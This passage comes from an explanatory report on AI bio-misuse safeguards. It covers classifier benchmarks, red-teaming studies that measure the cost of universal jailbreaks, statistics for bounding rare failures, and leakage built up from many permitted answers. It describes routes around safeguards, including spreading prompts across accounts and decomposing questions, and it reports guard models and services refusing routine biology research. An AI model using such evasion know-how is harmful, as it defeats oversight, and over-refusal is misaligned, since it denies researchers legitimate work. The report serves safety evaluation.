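The protection depends on how much less capable the weaker model is. In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) named Opus 5 as the replacement and described it as less capable in biology. But in Anthropic's September system card, Opus 5 scored 0.55 on the Virology Capabilities Test, and Mythos 5.1, the same underlying model as Fable 5.1, scored 0.58. On that measure, switching to Opus 5 withholds very little. The switch makes more sense as a way to withhold the newer model's research abilities, while the narrow classifiers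 guard against known weapons.

The August update cut the diversions by about 85%. Anthropic moved the boundary closer to dual-use research but left a margin, so the system still diverts some questions that are probably harmless. The company says it checked that the retrained classifier still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use requests, but it gives no detection rate. Anthropic kept the same biological safeguards for Fable 5.1 in September. According to an Anthropic help page, the classifiers check every request to both models.

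### Public guard models

Developers without the resources to build their own classifiers can download a guard model, which is a ready-made classifier for harmful content. LatchBio's *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation* tested six of them on 33 biology tasks with a hidden security risk and 40 routine research tasks. Each guard judged every task three times, and the majority verdict counted. These are the results for the four guards with published figures for both kinds of task:

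| Guard model | Risky tasks flagged | Routine tasks flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 76% | 55% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 24% | 28% |
| Shieldstral, at its strictest setting | 24% | More than 50% |
| Nemotron | 9% | 12% |

A guard that flagged half of all tasks at random would catch half of the risky ones and block half of the routine ones. Llama Guard 4 did somewhat better, and the other three flagged routine work more often than risky work. The guards seemed to react to the names of diseases. Five of the six blocked a project on controlling malaria, and four blocked a diagnostic test for Ebola. Llama Guard 4 applied its weapons category 34 times to legitimate research and only 3 times to risky tasks.

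OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. This reasoning often mentioned possible dual use, but the model still classified the request as harmless in 84% of its attempts at the risky tasks.

LatchBio chose tasks whose danger is hard to spot, and several of these guards were built for general harms such as hate speech, so the results don't show how well the guards would handle a plain request for a weapon. The results also cover only the screening of prompts. In an earlier study, LatchBio found that the commercial services of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, like these free guards, tended to refuse routine biology more often than tasks with a hidden risk.

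### Answers that are not prose

Some dangerous answers consist almost entirely of a protein sequence, the string of letters biologists use to write a protein's chain of amino acids. A classifier trained on prose may be unable to tell a toxin's sequence from a harmless protein's or from gibberish. Quan, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *A Blind Spot in Alignment*, gave 32 language models 631 requests to design toxic proteins. Twenty models refused fewer than 5% of the requests, and only five refused more than 90%.

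The researchers then used biological software to check whether each sequence resembled a real protein and was likely to be toxic. The median model produced a sequence that passed every check for 11.4% of requests, and the highest-scoring model did so for 50.7%. When the researchers asked language models to judge the same answers, the best judge caught only 17.5% of the sequences that the software had flagged, so a screen built on such a judge would miss most of them.

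These are computer predictions, and nobody made the proteins. The requests also concerned toxins, mostly from venomous animals, which can't spread from person to person as a virus can. The study is therefore better evidence of a gap in screening than of a route to a mass-casualty weapon.

Running the biological software on every answer would be too slow for a live service, according to Quan and colleagues, so they tried screening the requests instead. They compared two general guards with BioSafe-Guard, a small classifier that they built from a model of biomedical text and trained on just 600 examples:

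| Guard model | Toxin requests blocked | Harmless protein requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma | About 25% | 9.3% |
| Llama Guard 3 | About 84% | 11.3% |
| BioSafe-Guard | 98.9% | 1.0% |

A small specialist classifier can evidently do much better than a large general one. But most of the test requests followed a single template, which makes them easier to recognise than the more varied requests a real service receives. When the researchers disguised the purpose of the requests, BioSafe-Guard's detection rate fell to 92.0%.

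## Testing the safeguards by attack

A safeguard that does well on its developer's examples may do worse against people trying to get past it. Developers and outside groups therefore test models by attacking them, which is called red teaming. To interpret a claim such as "nobody broke it in 1,700 hours", a reader needs to know who was attacking, what they were allowed to do, and what would have counted as breaking it.

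### Designing the exercise

Company staff know how the safeguards work, but they may share the blind spots of the colleagues who built them. Outside specialists bring experience from attacking other models. A bounty programme attracts a larger and more varied group of testers, and automated tools can try thousands of attacks overnight.

Attackers can at least send prompts and read the answers, as any customer can. Testers often get more help, such as the grading program in Anthropic's public demonstration. This partly makes up for the shortness of a test, since a real attacker may have months.

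If a programme pays only for an attack that works on every question, someone who finds a way to get a single dangerous answer has little reason to report it. People who work on the same ten questions for weeks may also find an attack that works only on those ten. Testers can check for this by trying the attack on new questions.

Whether an attack counts as universal can depend on the threshold for success. An attack that gets a model to answer eight out of ten questions would not have counted in Anthropic's first bounty, which required all ten, but it would under a rule that requires 75%.

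### Why a list of old attacks isn't enough

The easiest test is to replay a fixed list of known attacks. This tends to overstate safety, because the developer has usually seen the same attacks. If the developer blocks 990 of 1,000 listed attacks, the failure rate is 1%, but that rate is weak evidence of how well the safeguards would block a new attack or a slightly changed version of one of the 990.

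A fixed list of attacks can't support a worst-case guarantee. A better test lets attackers see what the safeguards block, change their approach and try again. In his talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), a red-team leader at the UK AI Security Institute, said that his team develops more sophisticated attacks whenever defenders make progress. A good result therefore applies only to the attacks that existed at the time of the test.

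Failing a fixed list of attacks is much more informative than passing one. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) found in *Security Stress Test* that a public jailbreak written for an earlier DeepSeek model worked unchanged on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Low-skill attackers succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every area tested, including CBRN weapons.

### From ten minutes to seven hours

The best evidence that safeguards have improved comes from the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025 by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models in partnership with the leading companies. The institute measured how long its experts took to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in two leading systems released six months apart. They needed 10 minutes for the first system, using a weakness that was already public. The second required a new attack and took them more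 than 7 hours, about 40 times as long.

The UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested. It reports that these attacks extracted information almost as accurate as the answers of a similarly capable model without safeguards. In February 2026 the institute announced an automated way to generate universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

The fortyfold increase compares only two systems, so it doesn't establish a trend for the whole industry. Davies calls time a "pretty rough metric", and the time taken depends on the skill and luck of a few people. The institute expects that a novice would need far longer to develop a similar attack, but a novice who finds a finished attack online doesn't need the skill to develop one.

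Robustness also varied widely within the same period. Davies describes a model that took about 5 hours to break for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Recent models from different companies took from about 30 minutes to about 5 hours to break. The UK AI Security Institute found that, even within one category of misuse, some models answered certain harmful requests without any jailbreak.

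These differences mostly reflect how much work companies put into their safeguards. Using data from a public attack competition, the institute compared each model's resistance to attack with its capability, measured by its score on a set of difficult science questions called GPQA. Capability accounted for just under 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). A more capable model can be easier to attack if the separate model monitoring it hasn't improved as well.

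This is encouraging for developers because it means investing in safeguards works, but it also means nobody should expect safeguards to improve by themselves as models get better.

### What it cost to break four models

The institute's figures don't name the models, so readers can't use them to compare companies. In July 2026, FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, published a comparison that names the models it tested. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 building blocks of jailbreaks, mostly from public sources. They rewrote them because companies tend to block the exact wording of well-known attacks. The blocks can be combined in more than 100 million ways, of which the researchers tested 1,000 chosen at random and 500 chosen by one experienced attacker.

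They tried these attacks on 360 harmful requests, divided equally among five subjects: biology, chemistry, explosives, cyberattacks, and radiological and nuclear weapons. Half were technical requests, which specialists reviewed. The other half were less technical but more obviously harmful. An attack had to pass three rounds for a given model and subject:

1. It had to work on at least 4 of 8 requests.
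2. It then had to work on at least half of 24 new requests.
3. Finally, it had to work on at least 75% of all 72 requests in the subject, which made it a universal jailbreak.

The first round saves a great deal of money because testers can discard most weak attacks after eight requests. If each request is an independent trial, an attack that works 75% of the time has a 97% chance of passing, while one that works 10% of the time has about a 0.5% chance.

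| Model | Universal jailbreaks from 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks from 500 expert attacks | Average cost of finding one at random | Estimated cost for biology alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 | Over $14,200 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 | Over $14,200 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 | Over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 | Over $14,200 |

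The first three columns of results count attacks that were universal in at least one of the five subjects. By that measure, the cost of breaking the models varied more than a hundredfold. According to Timm and colleagues, the expert found roughly ten times as many universal jailbreaks as the random search. The expert's set was half the size of the random one, so the difference in success rate was larger. For Gemini, 46% of the expert's attacks were universal, compared with 1.8% of the random ones.

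The costs for the two strongest models are lower limits that depend on how much testing the researchers did. If 3 in 1,000 possible attacks were universal, a random sample of 1,000 would include none of them about 5% of the time (0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Finding none suggests, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 are universal. The researchers calculated the average cost of finding an attack that rare. If they had run 10,000 attacks without finding a universal one, the limit would have been about ten times as high, although the models would have been no safer.

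The last column matters most for biological weapons. It is the same for all four models because the search behind these estimates found no universal jailbreak for biology in any of them. Expert attackers had found ten such jailbreaks for the older Grok 4.3 but found none for Grok 4.5, although Grok 4.5 did no better than Grok 4.3 in the other four subjects. This fits the institute's finding that companies defend biology best. The paper's figures for biology contradict FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which says that $58 was enough to develop an attack on Grok 4.5 that worked in every subject.

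The biology result is also uncertain because the grading missed some successful attacks. A language model graded the answers for compliance, relevance, and how many of the expected harmful details they contained. When the researchers compared its grades with their own on a sample of 600 answers, they found it had missed 20 of the 60 successful attacks in biology. If it missed a third of the successes for every attack, even a perfect attack would score only 67%, below the 75% threshold. The misses can't be spread that evenly, since the same method found the ten jailbreaks for Grok 4.3, but the test could easily have missed some attacks that should have counted.

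The judge also didn't check whether the answers were correct. It compared them with details from answers by a jailbroken DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which had also written most of the requests. An answer could therefore match DeepSeek's mistakes and still count as a success. The researchers' use of DeepSeek also shows that someone refused by one model can try another.

### A minimum standard

FAR.AI used the same attacks to define a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. A model meets the standard if no known or easily discovered version of these attacks can reliably get operational help with CBRN weapons, explosives or cyberattacks. Timm and colleagues argue that any leading developer could meet the standard, because others already use the necessary defences and have described them publicly. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did not meet it.

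The standard is deliberately easy to meet. It leaves out attacks that adapt to a model's responses, which can be especially effective against the strongest safeguards but cost too much to run on this scale. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, Adam Gleave, who leads FAR.AI, describes the result as a minimum that every deployed model should reach. Passing shows that a model resists cheap attacks, but does not show how it would do against experts like those at the institute.

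Rohin Shah, who directs AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, replied that the results are not a comprehensive assessment of Gemini's security, because some jailbreaks are more serious than others. That is a fair point about the totals, which count every universal jailbreak equally, but it doesn't explain why two competitors withstood all 1,500 attacks while Gemini failed against 249.

### Newer models and other tests

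Newer versions have replaced at least three of the four models. Anthropic now offers Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI has released GPT-6 Astra and then GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, and Google has released Gemini 4 Neon. The July results may not apply to these newer models, because a company can strengthen or weaken its safeguards between versions.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* has more recent figures. Its benchmark for biological misuse covers 54 models and reports the chance that a single attempt to get help with biological weapons will succeed. For Gemini 4 Neon, the chance is 6.2%. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have about a 47% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, and about 96% in fifty. Real attempts aren't independent, because an attacker learns from failures and a company may close the account, but a persistent attacker can still have a high chance of success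 when the rate for one attempt is low. On the equivalent test for chemical weapons, Gemini 4 Neon scored 5.7% and GPT-6.2 Astra 1.4%, so the gap between companies hasn't closed. In December 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* introduced an index that tests whether models keep refusing under common attacks and whether they still answer harmless questions.

The technology company Cisco reported attack success rates from 8% to 88% across 15 models, according to The Next Web, and some safeguards failed within five turns of conversation. Cisco's own report on 15 models includes categories as mild as profanity, so if the range comes from that test, it is a poor guide to how often attacks would extract biological weapons information.

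### Is a universal jailbreak the right thing to measure?

Most of these tests count universal jailbreaks, but a determined group may need only one attack that works on one topic. Even if the group needs a universal jailbreak, ten hours of work is a minor obstacle. Ten hours is about 3% of two months of full-time work, and a weapons project would probably take much longer than two months.

Davies explains that testers concentrate on universal jailbreaks because a harmful project requires many exchanges with the model, so an attacker needs a method that keeps working. If a novice needs answers to 30 forbidden questions and each answer takes ten hours to extract separately, the total is 300 hours. With a universal jailbreak that took ten hours to find, the novice could get most of the answers straight away.

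This argument is much weaker for experts. Someone who lacks only two details, like the mechanic with the missing bolt settings, could get them separately in 20 hours. Tests for universal jailbreaks can also miss attacks that would be good enough for such a person. FAR.AI's 36 technical biology requests cover six topics equally, so an attack that worked perfectly on one topic and failed on the rest would answer 6 of the 36. The researchers would almost certainly discard it in the first round, even though it would give a group interested only in that topic everything it wanted.

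Governments may act against a model before anyone finds a universal jailbreak. In June 2026, a US order under export controls led Anthropic to take Claude Fable 5 offline within days of its release. According to GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, Anthropic implied that the reason was one specific jailbreak method.

Defenders of current safeguards have three replies. The first is that searching for a jailbreak exposes the attacker. If fewer than 3 in 1,000 random attacks work on a model, and the attacker tries each on eight questions, an average search takes more than 2,600 dangerous prompts. Even if the company noticed only one such prompt in a thousand, it would have about a 93% chance of noticing at least one. However, attackers can reduce this risk by spreading prompts over many accounts or practising on a model that runs on their own computer. The company also has to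 act on what it notices, and a legitimate virologist may trigger many of the same alarms.

Companies can also repair a weakness once they know about it. After Anthropic introduced its ASL-3 protections, outside testers spent about 40 person-hours finding a general way past the biology filters and reported it to the company, which fixed it. An attacker would keep such a discovery secret, so repairs depend on honest researchers finding the same weakness or on the company's own monitoring. A repair comes too late if the attacker already has the answers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that researchers who want to report jailbreaks face inconsistent procedures and confidentiality agreements that suppress publication. These researchers may also break a company's rules by testing for harmful answers.

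The third reply is that a jailbroken model often gives worse answers, because the attack distracts it or distorts the question. Developers can no longer count on this effect, known as the jailbreak tax. Earlier research found it, but Timm and colleagues cite newer work showing that it disappears as models become more capable, and the institute's attacks also reduced accuracy only slightly.

The UK AI Security Institute argues, more modestly, that safeguards are useful even if experts can break them. Building a model with any given ability gets cheaper over time, so dangerous abilities will eventually spread to models without good protection. Strong safeguards on the leading models can delay this and give governments time to prepare other defences. This is a good reason to make jailbreaks harder, especially for novices, but it is much less reassuring about a well-funded group that can already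 spare a week of an expert's time.

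## What the test results can and cannot show

If testers attack a model 1,000 times and every attempt fails, the true success rate could still be above zero. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) describes a rule from medical statistics for estimating how high it could be. Under this "rule of three", if something hasn't happened in n independent trials, its probability is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. After 1,000 failed attempts, the limit is about 3 in 1,000.

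To see where the 3 comes from, let p be the chance that one attempt succeeds. All n attempts then fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The limit is the value of p at which this probability drops to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and the approximation is good when n is above 30.

A developer who wants to establish a limit ε by testing alone needs about 3/ε attempts without a single success. A developer who allows one forbidden answer a year would need about 940 million attempts for a service with 10 requests a second, and about 1.1 trillion for one with a billion requests a day. Anthropic's final classifier system faced about 198,000 attempts. Even if all of them had failed, the limit would have been about 1 in 66,000. At that limit, if one request in a million were an attack, the developer of a service with a billion requests a day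 could still expect up to five or six successful attacks a year.

### Why the rule fails for attackers

Those figures are too optimistic because the rule assumes independent attempts, and attackers usually vary one idea until it works or they give up. If 1,000 attempts are small variations on ten ideas, they count as about ten independent attempts, and the exact formula with n = 10 gives a limit of 26% instead of 0.3%. People attacking Anthropic's final system made about 114 attempts an hour, so many of these were probably small variations too.

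The rule also requires future attempts to have the same chance of success as the tested ones. FAR.AI's random search meets both conditions, because the researchers drew their attacks at random from a fixed set. Their limit of about 3 in 1,000 applies to anyone else who draws attacks at random from that set. But it is a poor guide to how often an expert would succeed, since the expert's attacks on Gemini 3.1 Pro worked far more often than the random ones.

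Software testers have the same problem with fuzzing, in which one program feeds another huge numbers of inputs to see whether any cause a fault. Böhme (2018), in *Assurance in Software Testing*, explains that the usual statistics work for a fuzzer that ignores its earlier results but not for one that learns from them, because the chance that a learning fuzzer finds a fault is supposed to rise as it goes on.

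Böhme borrows a more informative estimate from ecology. After examining n insects in a forest, an ecologist can estimate the chance that the next one belongs to a new species as f₁/n, where f₁ is the number of species seen exactly once. For a tester, a species is a kind of behaviour. If 20 kinds of behaviour each appear exactly once in 10,000 tests, the next test has about a 1 in 500 chance of showing something new. If no test has yet produced a harmful answer, this is also an upper estimate of the chance that the next one will. The estimate needs correcting if the tester adapts, and it applies only to attackers with similar or fewer resources and to weaknesses that the tester's tools can reach and recognise.

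Adaptive testing can also make a model look worse than it is in ordinary use. *CART* (2026) describes an automated attacker that concentrates on weaknesses it has already found, and cautions that its results do not estimate how often failures occur in deployment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that a red team's members, instructions, number of rounds and available tools can all change the outcome considerably.

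### One weakness in 198,000 attempts

The small counts in Anthropic's classifier tests leave the true rates of serious weaknesses very uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues compared four systems by the number of serious weaknesses that attackers found per 1,000 attempts. The last column gives the 95% confidence interval for each true rate, assuming the attempts were independent.

| System | Serious weaknesses | Attempts | Rate per 1,000 | 95% interval |
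|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output screens | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.0100 to 0.0320 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0088 | 0.0011 to 0.0320 |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.0029 to 0.0205 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.0001 to 0.0281 |

The final system's rate is almost four times lower than the oldest system's rate of 0.0187, but this estimate is based on a single discovery. Its interval is so wide that the final system's true rate could be about 150 times lower than the oldest system's, or 1.5 times higher.

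Another way to see this is to suppose that the final system was no better than the oldest one. Testers would then have found 3.7 weaknesses on average in 198,000 attempts, and the chance of finding one or none is

e^(−3.7) × (1 + 3.7) ≈ 0.12.

A system with no improvement would produce a result at least this good about 12% of the time. Allowing for the uncertainty in the older rate raises this to about 15%. About 300,000 attempts with only one discovery would have been enough to put the older rate outside the interval.

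The evidence is somewhat better for the three newer systems together, which had 8 weaknesses in 993,000 attempts. If all four systems were equally easy to break, the newer three would have done this well 4–5% of the time. All three read the answer alongside the prompt, so the result supports that design change more than the final system.

Cunningham and colleagues have other evidence for the final system, but it has the same weakness. Four attacks on the oldest system succeeded on all eight questions, and none on the final system did. Even at the oldest system's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced only 1.1 such attacks on average, and none about a third of the time.

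The one serious weakness took 30 hours to find, longer than the quickest discovery for any other system. This comparison favours systems with few discoveries. If discovery times followed the same pattern for a system with one discovery and a system with 13, the single discovery would take longer than the quickest of the 13 about 93% of the time (13/14). The researchers use the rate per attempt as their main measure because the other measures depend more on how much testing each system received.

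The tests also changed, and it is unclear whether the changes together helped or hurt the newer systems' results. The oldest system protected Claude Sonnet 3.7, the next two protected Claude Opus 4, and the final one protected Claude Sonnet 4.5. Before the last two tests, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions and gave testers practice questions with their grading rubrics, which probably improved the attacks. It also stopped deducting attempts from testers' credits, which may have encouraged more casual attempts and so lowered the rate. Finally, it raised the reward for universal attacks and cut it for attacks that answered fewer questions, so a tester whose attack worked on six questions, enough to count as a serious weakness, had less reason to report it.

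The final system is probably still harder to break than the oldest one. The counts can't show how much harder, and they apply to the people who joined the bounty, not to experts like those who broke the two-stage cascade.

### Forecasting the worst of many prompts

A count records only whether each attempt succeeded. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more from each prompt by measuring how close it came. A prompt that produces a refusal 9,999 times in 10,000 looks safe in a single trial, but it is much more worrying than one that would need a trillion trials. Their method has four steps:

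1. For each test prompt, estimate p, the probability that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour.
2. Convert p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which is higher for more dangerous prompts.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, ln S(ψ) = aψ + b, where S(ψ) is the share of prompts that score above ψ.
4. Extend the line to find the score that only one prompt in n would exceed, ψ(n) = −(ln n + b)/a, and convert it back into a probability, p(n) = exp(−exp(−ψ(n))).

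The slope a is negative because fewer prompts reach the higher scores. The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records. For many kinds of data, the largest values follow one of three patterns, one of which gives a straight line here.

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, one in 100 has at least a one-in-a-million chance of producing a forbidden answer, and one in 1,000 has at least a one-in-10,000 chance. If the line continues, the forecasts are:

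| Prompts | Forecast for the most dangerous prompt |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.7% |
| 1 billion | 45% |

Even if the model almost certainly gave no forbidden answers during a test, the results can imply that a large service will receive a prompt that gets a forbidden answer in nearly half of attempts.

Jones and colleagues tested whether a small set of prompts can forecast the worst result from a much larger set. They used Claude models from 2024 and up to 100,000 machine-written prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. To save computation, they mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence for each substance. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sizes they tried, 72% of the forecasts were that close, and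 34% were too low. A simpler method that assumed a bell curve was too low 72% of the time.

The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If this average and the 72% describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by a factor of more than 3,000 on average. Errors this large may be acceptable for deciding which risks to examine next, but they are far too large to support a guarantee.

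The method also assumes that the prompts a service will receive come from the same distribution as the test prompts. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that real adversaries may adapt to the model and that they didn't test this. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) used the method to forecast the chance that a model's reply to toxic prompts from real users would begin with an offensive word. The forecast for the worst prompt was too low for all eleven models they tested.

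Schwarzer and Niekum give two reasons a forecast can be too low. The line may bend upwards beyond the tested range, or the service may receive a rare kind of prompt that the test set lacked. More data of the same kind won't necessarily solve the second problem. If a model's responses to common prompts are a poor guide to its responses to rare ones, no forecast from the common ones can be reliable. A jailbreak that nobody has invented yet is an extreme case, because it can't be in any test set.

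One proposal is to train the model so that the forecast becomes accurate. In a game where a 600-million-parameter model had to keep a password secret, this training cut the forecast's squared error by a factor of about 60 and made the worst leak far less likely. But the trained models were tested only on new examples of the kinds of prompt used in training, so the result doesn't extend to unknown kinds of attack.

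### How risky is a single prompt?

These forecasts require the probability of a harmful answer to each test prompt, which is hard to measure when it is tiny. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) first put 313 harmful questions to several models repeatedly, without jailbreaks. When they took only the most predictable answer to each question, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the questions. When they sampled 10,000 random answers to each, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the questions.

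To avoid drawing so many answers, they used importance sampling. They drew answers from an altered, less cautious copy of the model and corrected for the difference:

estimated risk = average of h(y) × p(y) / q(y)

Here h(y) is 1 if the answer y is harmful and 0 if it isn't, p(y) is the probability of y under the real model, and q(y) is its probability under the altered copy. If the copy is 1,000 times as likely as the real model to produce a particular harmful answer, that answer counts as a thousandth of an answer. This method matched the results of plain sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer answers.

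Nazeri and colleagues compute a provable lower bound on the probability of a harmful answer, also for one fixed prompt. They treat the possible answers as a tree in which each branch adds a token. Plain sampling follows random paths, so it nearly always produces refusals. Their search instead compares the model's internal activity on examples of harmful and harmless answers, then explores the branches that look most like the harmful ones without being too improbable. Whenever it reaches a harmful answer, it adds that path's exact probability to a running total. The total can't exceed the true probability, because it leaves out any harmful path the search hasn't reached. If the search chooses branches poorly, it finds fewer harmful answers, but the total is still a valid lower bound.

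The table compares the two methods for two prompts about explosives, with a budget of only 1,000 tokens. Temperature controls how random the model's choices are, and higher values make unlikely tokens more common.

| Model | Temperature | Plain sampling, 95% interval | Guided search, proven minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 0.2 | 0 to 0.038 | 3.76 × 10⁻¹⁹ |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 1.0 | 0 to 0.052 | 4.25 × 10⁻⁷ |
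| Phi-4 | 1.0 | 0 to 0.264 | 2.27 × 10⁻¹⁴ |

Plain sampling found no harmful answers in any of these cases. In the second row, the guided search proved that the risk is at least 1 in 2.4 million. The upper limit, about 1 in 19, comes from sampling alone and holds only with 95% confidence. The true risk could be anywhere between these limits, a range of five orders of magnitude. The definition of harm was also crude, since an answer counted as harmful if it contained any of three chemical names, whether or not the instructions would work.

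A developer needs an upper bound on the risk, but the proof gives only a lower bound. This result would refute a claim that the risk is below one in a billion, but no result of this kind could confirm such a claim. Sampling could confirm it for a single prompt, but only if about three billion answers were sampled and none were harmful.

Even that would cover only one prompt. Angell and colleagues had a language model reword the harmful questions without trying to get around the safeguards. For one question about demeaning people, the worst of 25 rewordings raised the Llama model's risk from about 1 in 7 million to 1 in 700. An attacker chooses the wording, so a limit that applies to only one wording gives very little protection. Domain certification avoids this problem because its limit doesn't depend on the prompt.

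### Evidence for a worst-case claim

A claim about every prompt needs evidence that doesn't depend on which prompts the testers tried. A proof like the one behind domain certification provides this. Instead of searching all possible prompts, testers have the more manageable job of checking the proof's assumptions, such as how much probability the guide model gives to forbidden text, and checking whether the software carries out the test the proof describes. Software faults deserve particular attention because Cunningham and colleagues found that they can work as jailbreaks even when the classifiers work correctly.

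Without a proof that no prompt will work, the best evidence would be that the model doesn't have the knowledge. Testers can check this by switching off the classifiers, removing the refusals and retraining the model on related material, which gives them more power than any customer of a hosted service has. If experts still can't get a forbidden answer, a customer who can only write prompts is unlikely to get one, unless the prompt supplies what is missing. This conclusion depends on how good the testers' retraining was, and Rosati and colleagues showed how much a small change in method can speed up recovery. But an attempt to restore the knowledge tests many possible prompts at once, so one failed attempt is more informative than one failed jailbreak.

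Developers who claim only that an attack would cost too much need a different kind of test. Before testing starts, they should specify the attacker, the attacker's budget, and what will count as success. The testers should be at least as skilled as that attacker, have more time, and be free to change their methods. If the testers fail, the claim is reasonable for attackers with no more skill or money than the one specified, until somebody publishes a better method or the developer changes the system.

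If testers find weaknesses, the number of times each one was found can give an estimate of how many remain. Böhme gives a formula from ecology for the number of species not yet seen, f₁² / (2f₂), where f₁ is the number of species seen exactly once and f₂ is the number seen exactly twice. If separate teams find 12 weaknesses, 8 of them once and 4 of them twice, the formula gives an estimate of about 8 more. If all 12 had been found only once, a variant of the formula for that case would give 66. The estimate is rough, and it is valid only if the teams don't share their methods during the test.

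## Harm spread over many permitted answers, and control over who may ask

A model that never gives a forbidden answer can still help someone make a weapon, if that person learns enough from answers that are each permitted. Similarly, a burglar can plan to rob a hotel safe by asking staff when the guard changes shift, where the manager's office is and when the cleaners leave. The staff have good reason to answer each question.

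*Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of attacker. A security adversary wants the model to produce a particular forbidden output, and either gets it or doesn't. An inferential adversary wants to know something, and makes progress with every answer that makes the truth easier to guess. The limit P(F | x) ≤ ε protects only against the security adversary. The inferential adversary's conclusion need not appear in any single answer, so a model can meet the limit while the attacker infers the conclusion from several permitted answers.

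### Measuring what an attacker learns

Glukhov and colleagues measure an attacker's progress by the change in belief. If the attacker gives the right answer a probability of p₀ before the conversation and p₁ after it, then

leakage = p₁ × ln(p₁ / p₀).

The logarithm measures how much the belief has grown. Multiplying by p₁ gives more weight to attackers who end up nearly certain. A rise from 10% to 90% leaks about 1.98, while a rise from 0.1% to 0.9%, also ninefold, leaks only 0.02. The expected leakage is the average over all the replies the system might give. If a question has several forbidden answers, their leakages are added.

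Suppose a prize is in one of 16 lockers, and an attacker thinks each is equally likely. A clerk refuses to name the locker but will say whether it is in the top half of the wall, whether it is in the left half, and so on. Each reply halves the number of possible lockers.

| Replies | Lockers left | Belief in the right locker | Leakage so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 6.25% | 0 |
| 1 | 8 | 12.5% | 0.09 |
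| 2 | 4 | 25% | 0.35 |
| 3 | 2 | 50% | 1.04 |
| 4 | 1 | 100% | 2.77 |

Each of these replies leaks only 0.09 by itself, so a rule that blocked replies leaking more than 0.1 would allow all four. Together they leak 32 times as much as one, and the attacker can open the locker.

Glukhov and colleagues tested the idea on 35 biology and 64 chemistry questions from WMDP, all of which a guard model had flagged as unsafe. They used a small language model as the attacker to question a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with filtered inputs and outputs. In biology, average leakage was 0.95 from permitted questions and 0.43 from a well-known jailbreak. With a different attacker model, the figures were 0.59 and 0.28. If the attacker started with a one-in-four guess, a leakage of 0.95 would raise its confidence to about 81%, and 0.43 would raise it to about 55%.

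The experiment shows that filters can miss this kind of learning. It gives little evidence of how much that learning would help someone in a laboratory, because choosing among four options is much easier than planning an experiment. The researchers also used only one jailbreak for comparison, and stronger ones might leak more. More recently, Russinovich, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) found in *Divide, Consult, Conquer* that consulting a safeguarded model can improve a weaker model's answers on harmful tasks, although in biology the gains were smaller for the stages closest to weaponisation.

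### The price of limiting leakage

A developer could try to limit the leakage itself. Glukhov and colleagues define a censorship mechanism as a program between the model and the user that can change the replies. It satisfies their worst-case guarantee if the expected leakage over k exchanges is at most ε, for every choice of k questions and every attacker in a set that the developer specifies.

Nobody can check every combination of k questions, so the researchers start from a mechanism that limits the leakage of a single exchange to ε. They then prove that

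leakage over k exchanges ≤ kε + D,

where D measures how much the replies depend on one another once the attacker's target is fixed. If ε is 0.001, a thousand exchanges can leak 1 even when D is zero.

D can also be large. Suppose one clerk adds a random number from 1 to 16 to the locker number, wrapping from 16 back to 1, and reveals only the result. Another clerk reveals the random number. Neither reply alone gives any information about the locker, so ε is zero, but together they identify it exactly, so D accounts for the entire leak.

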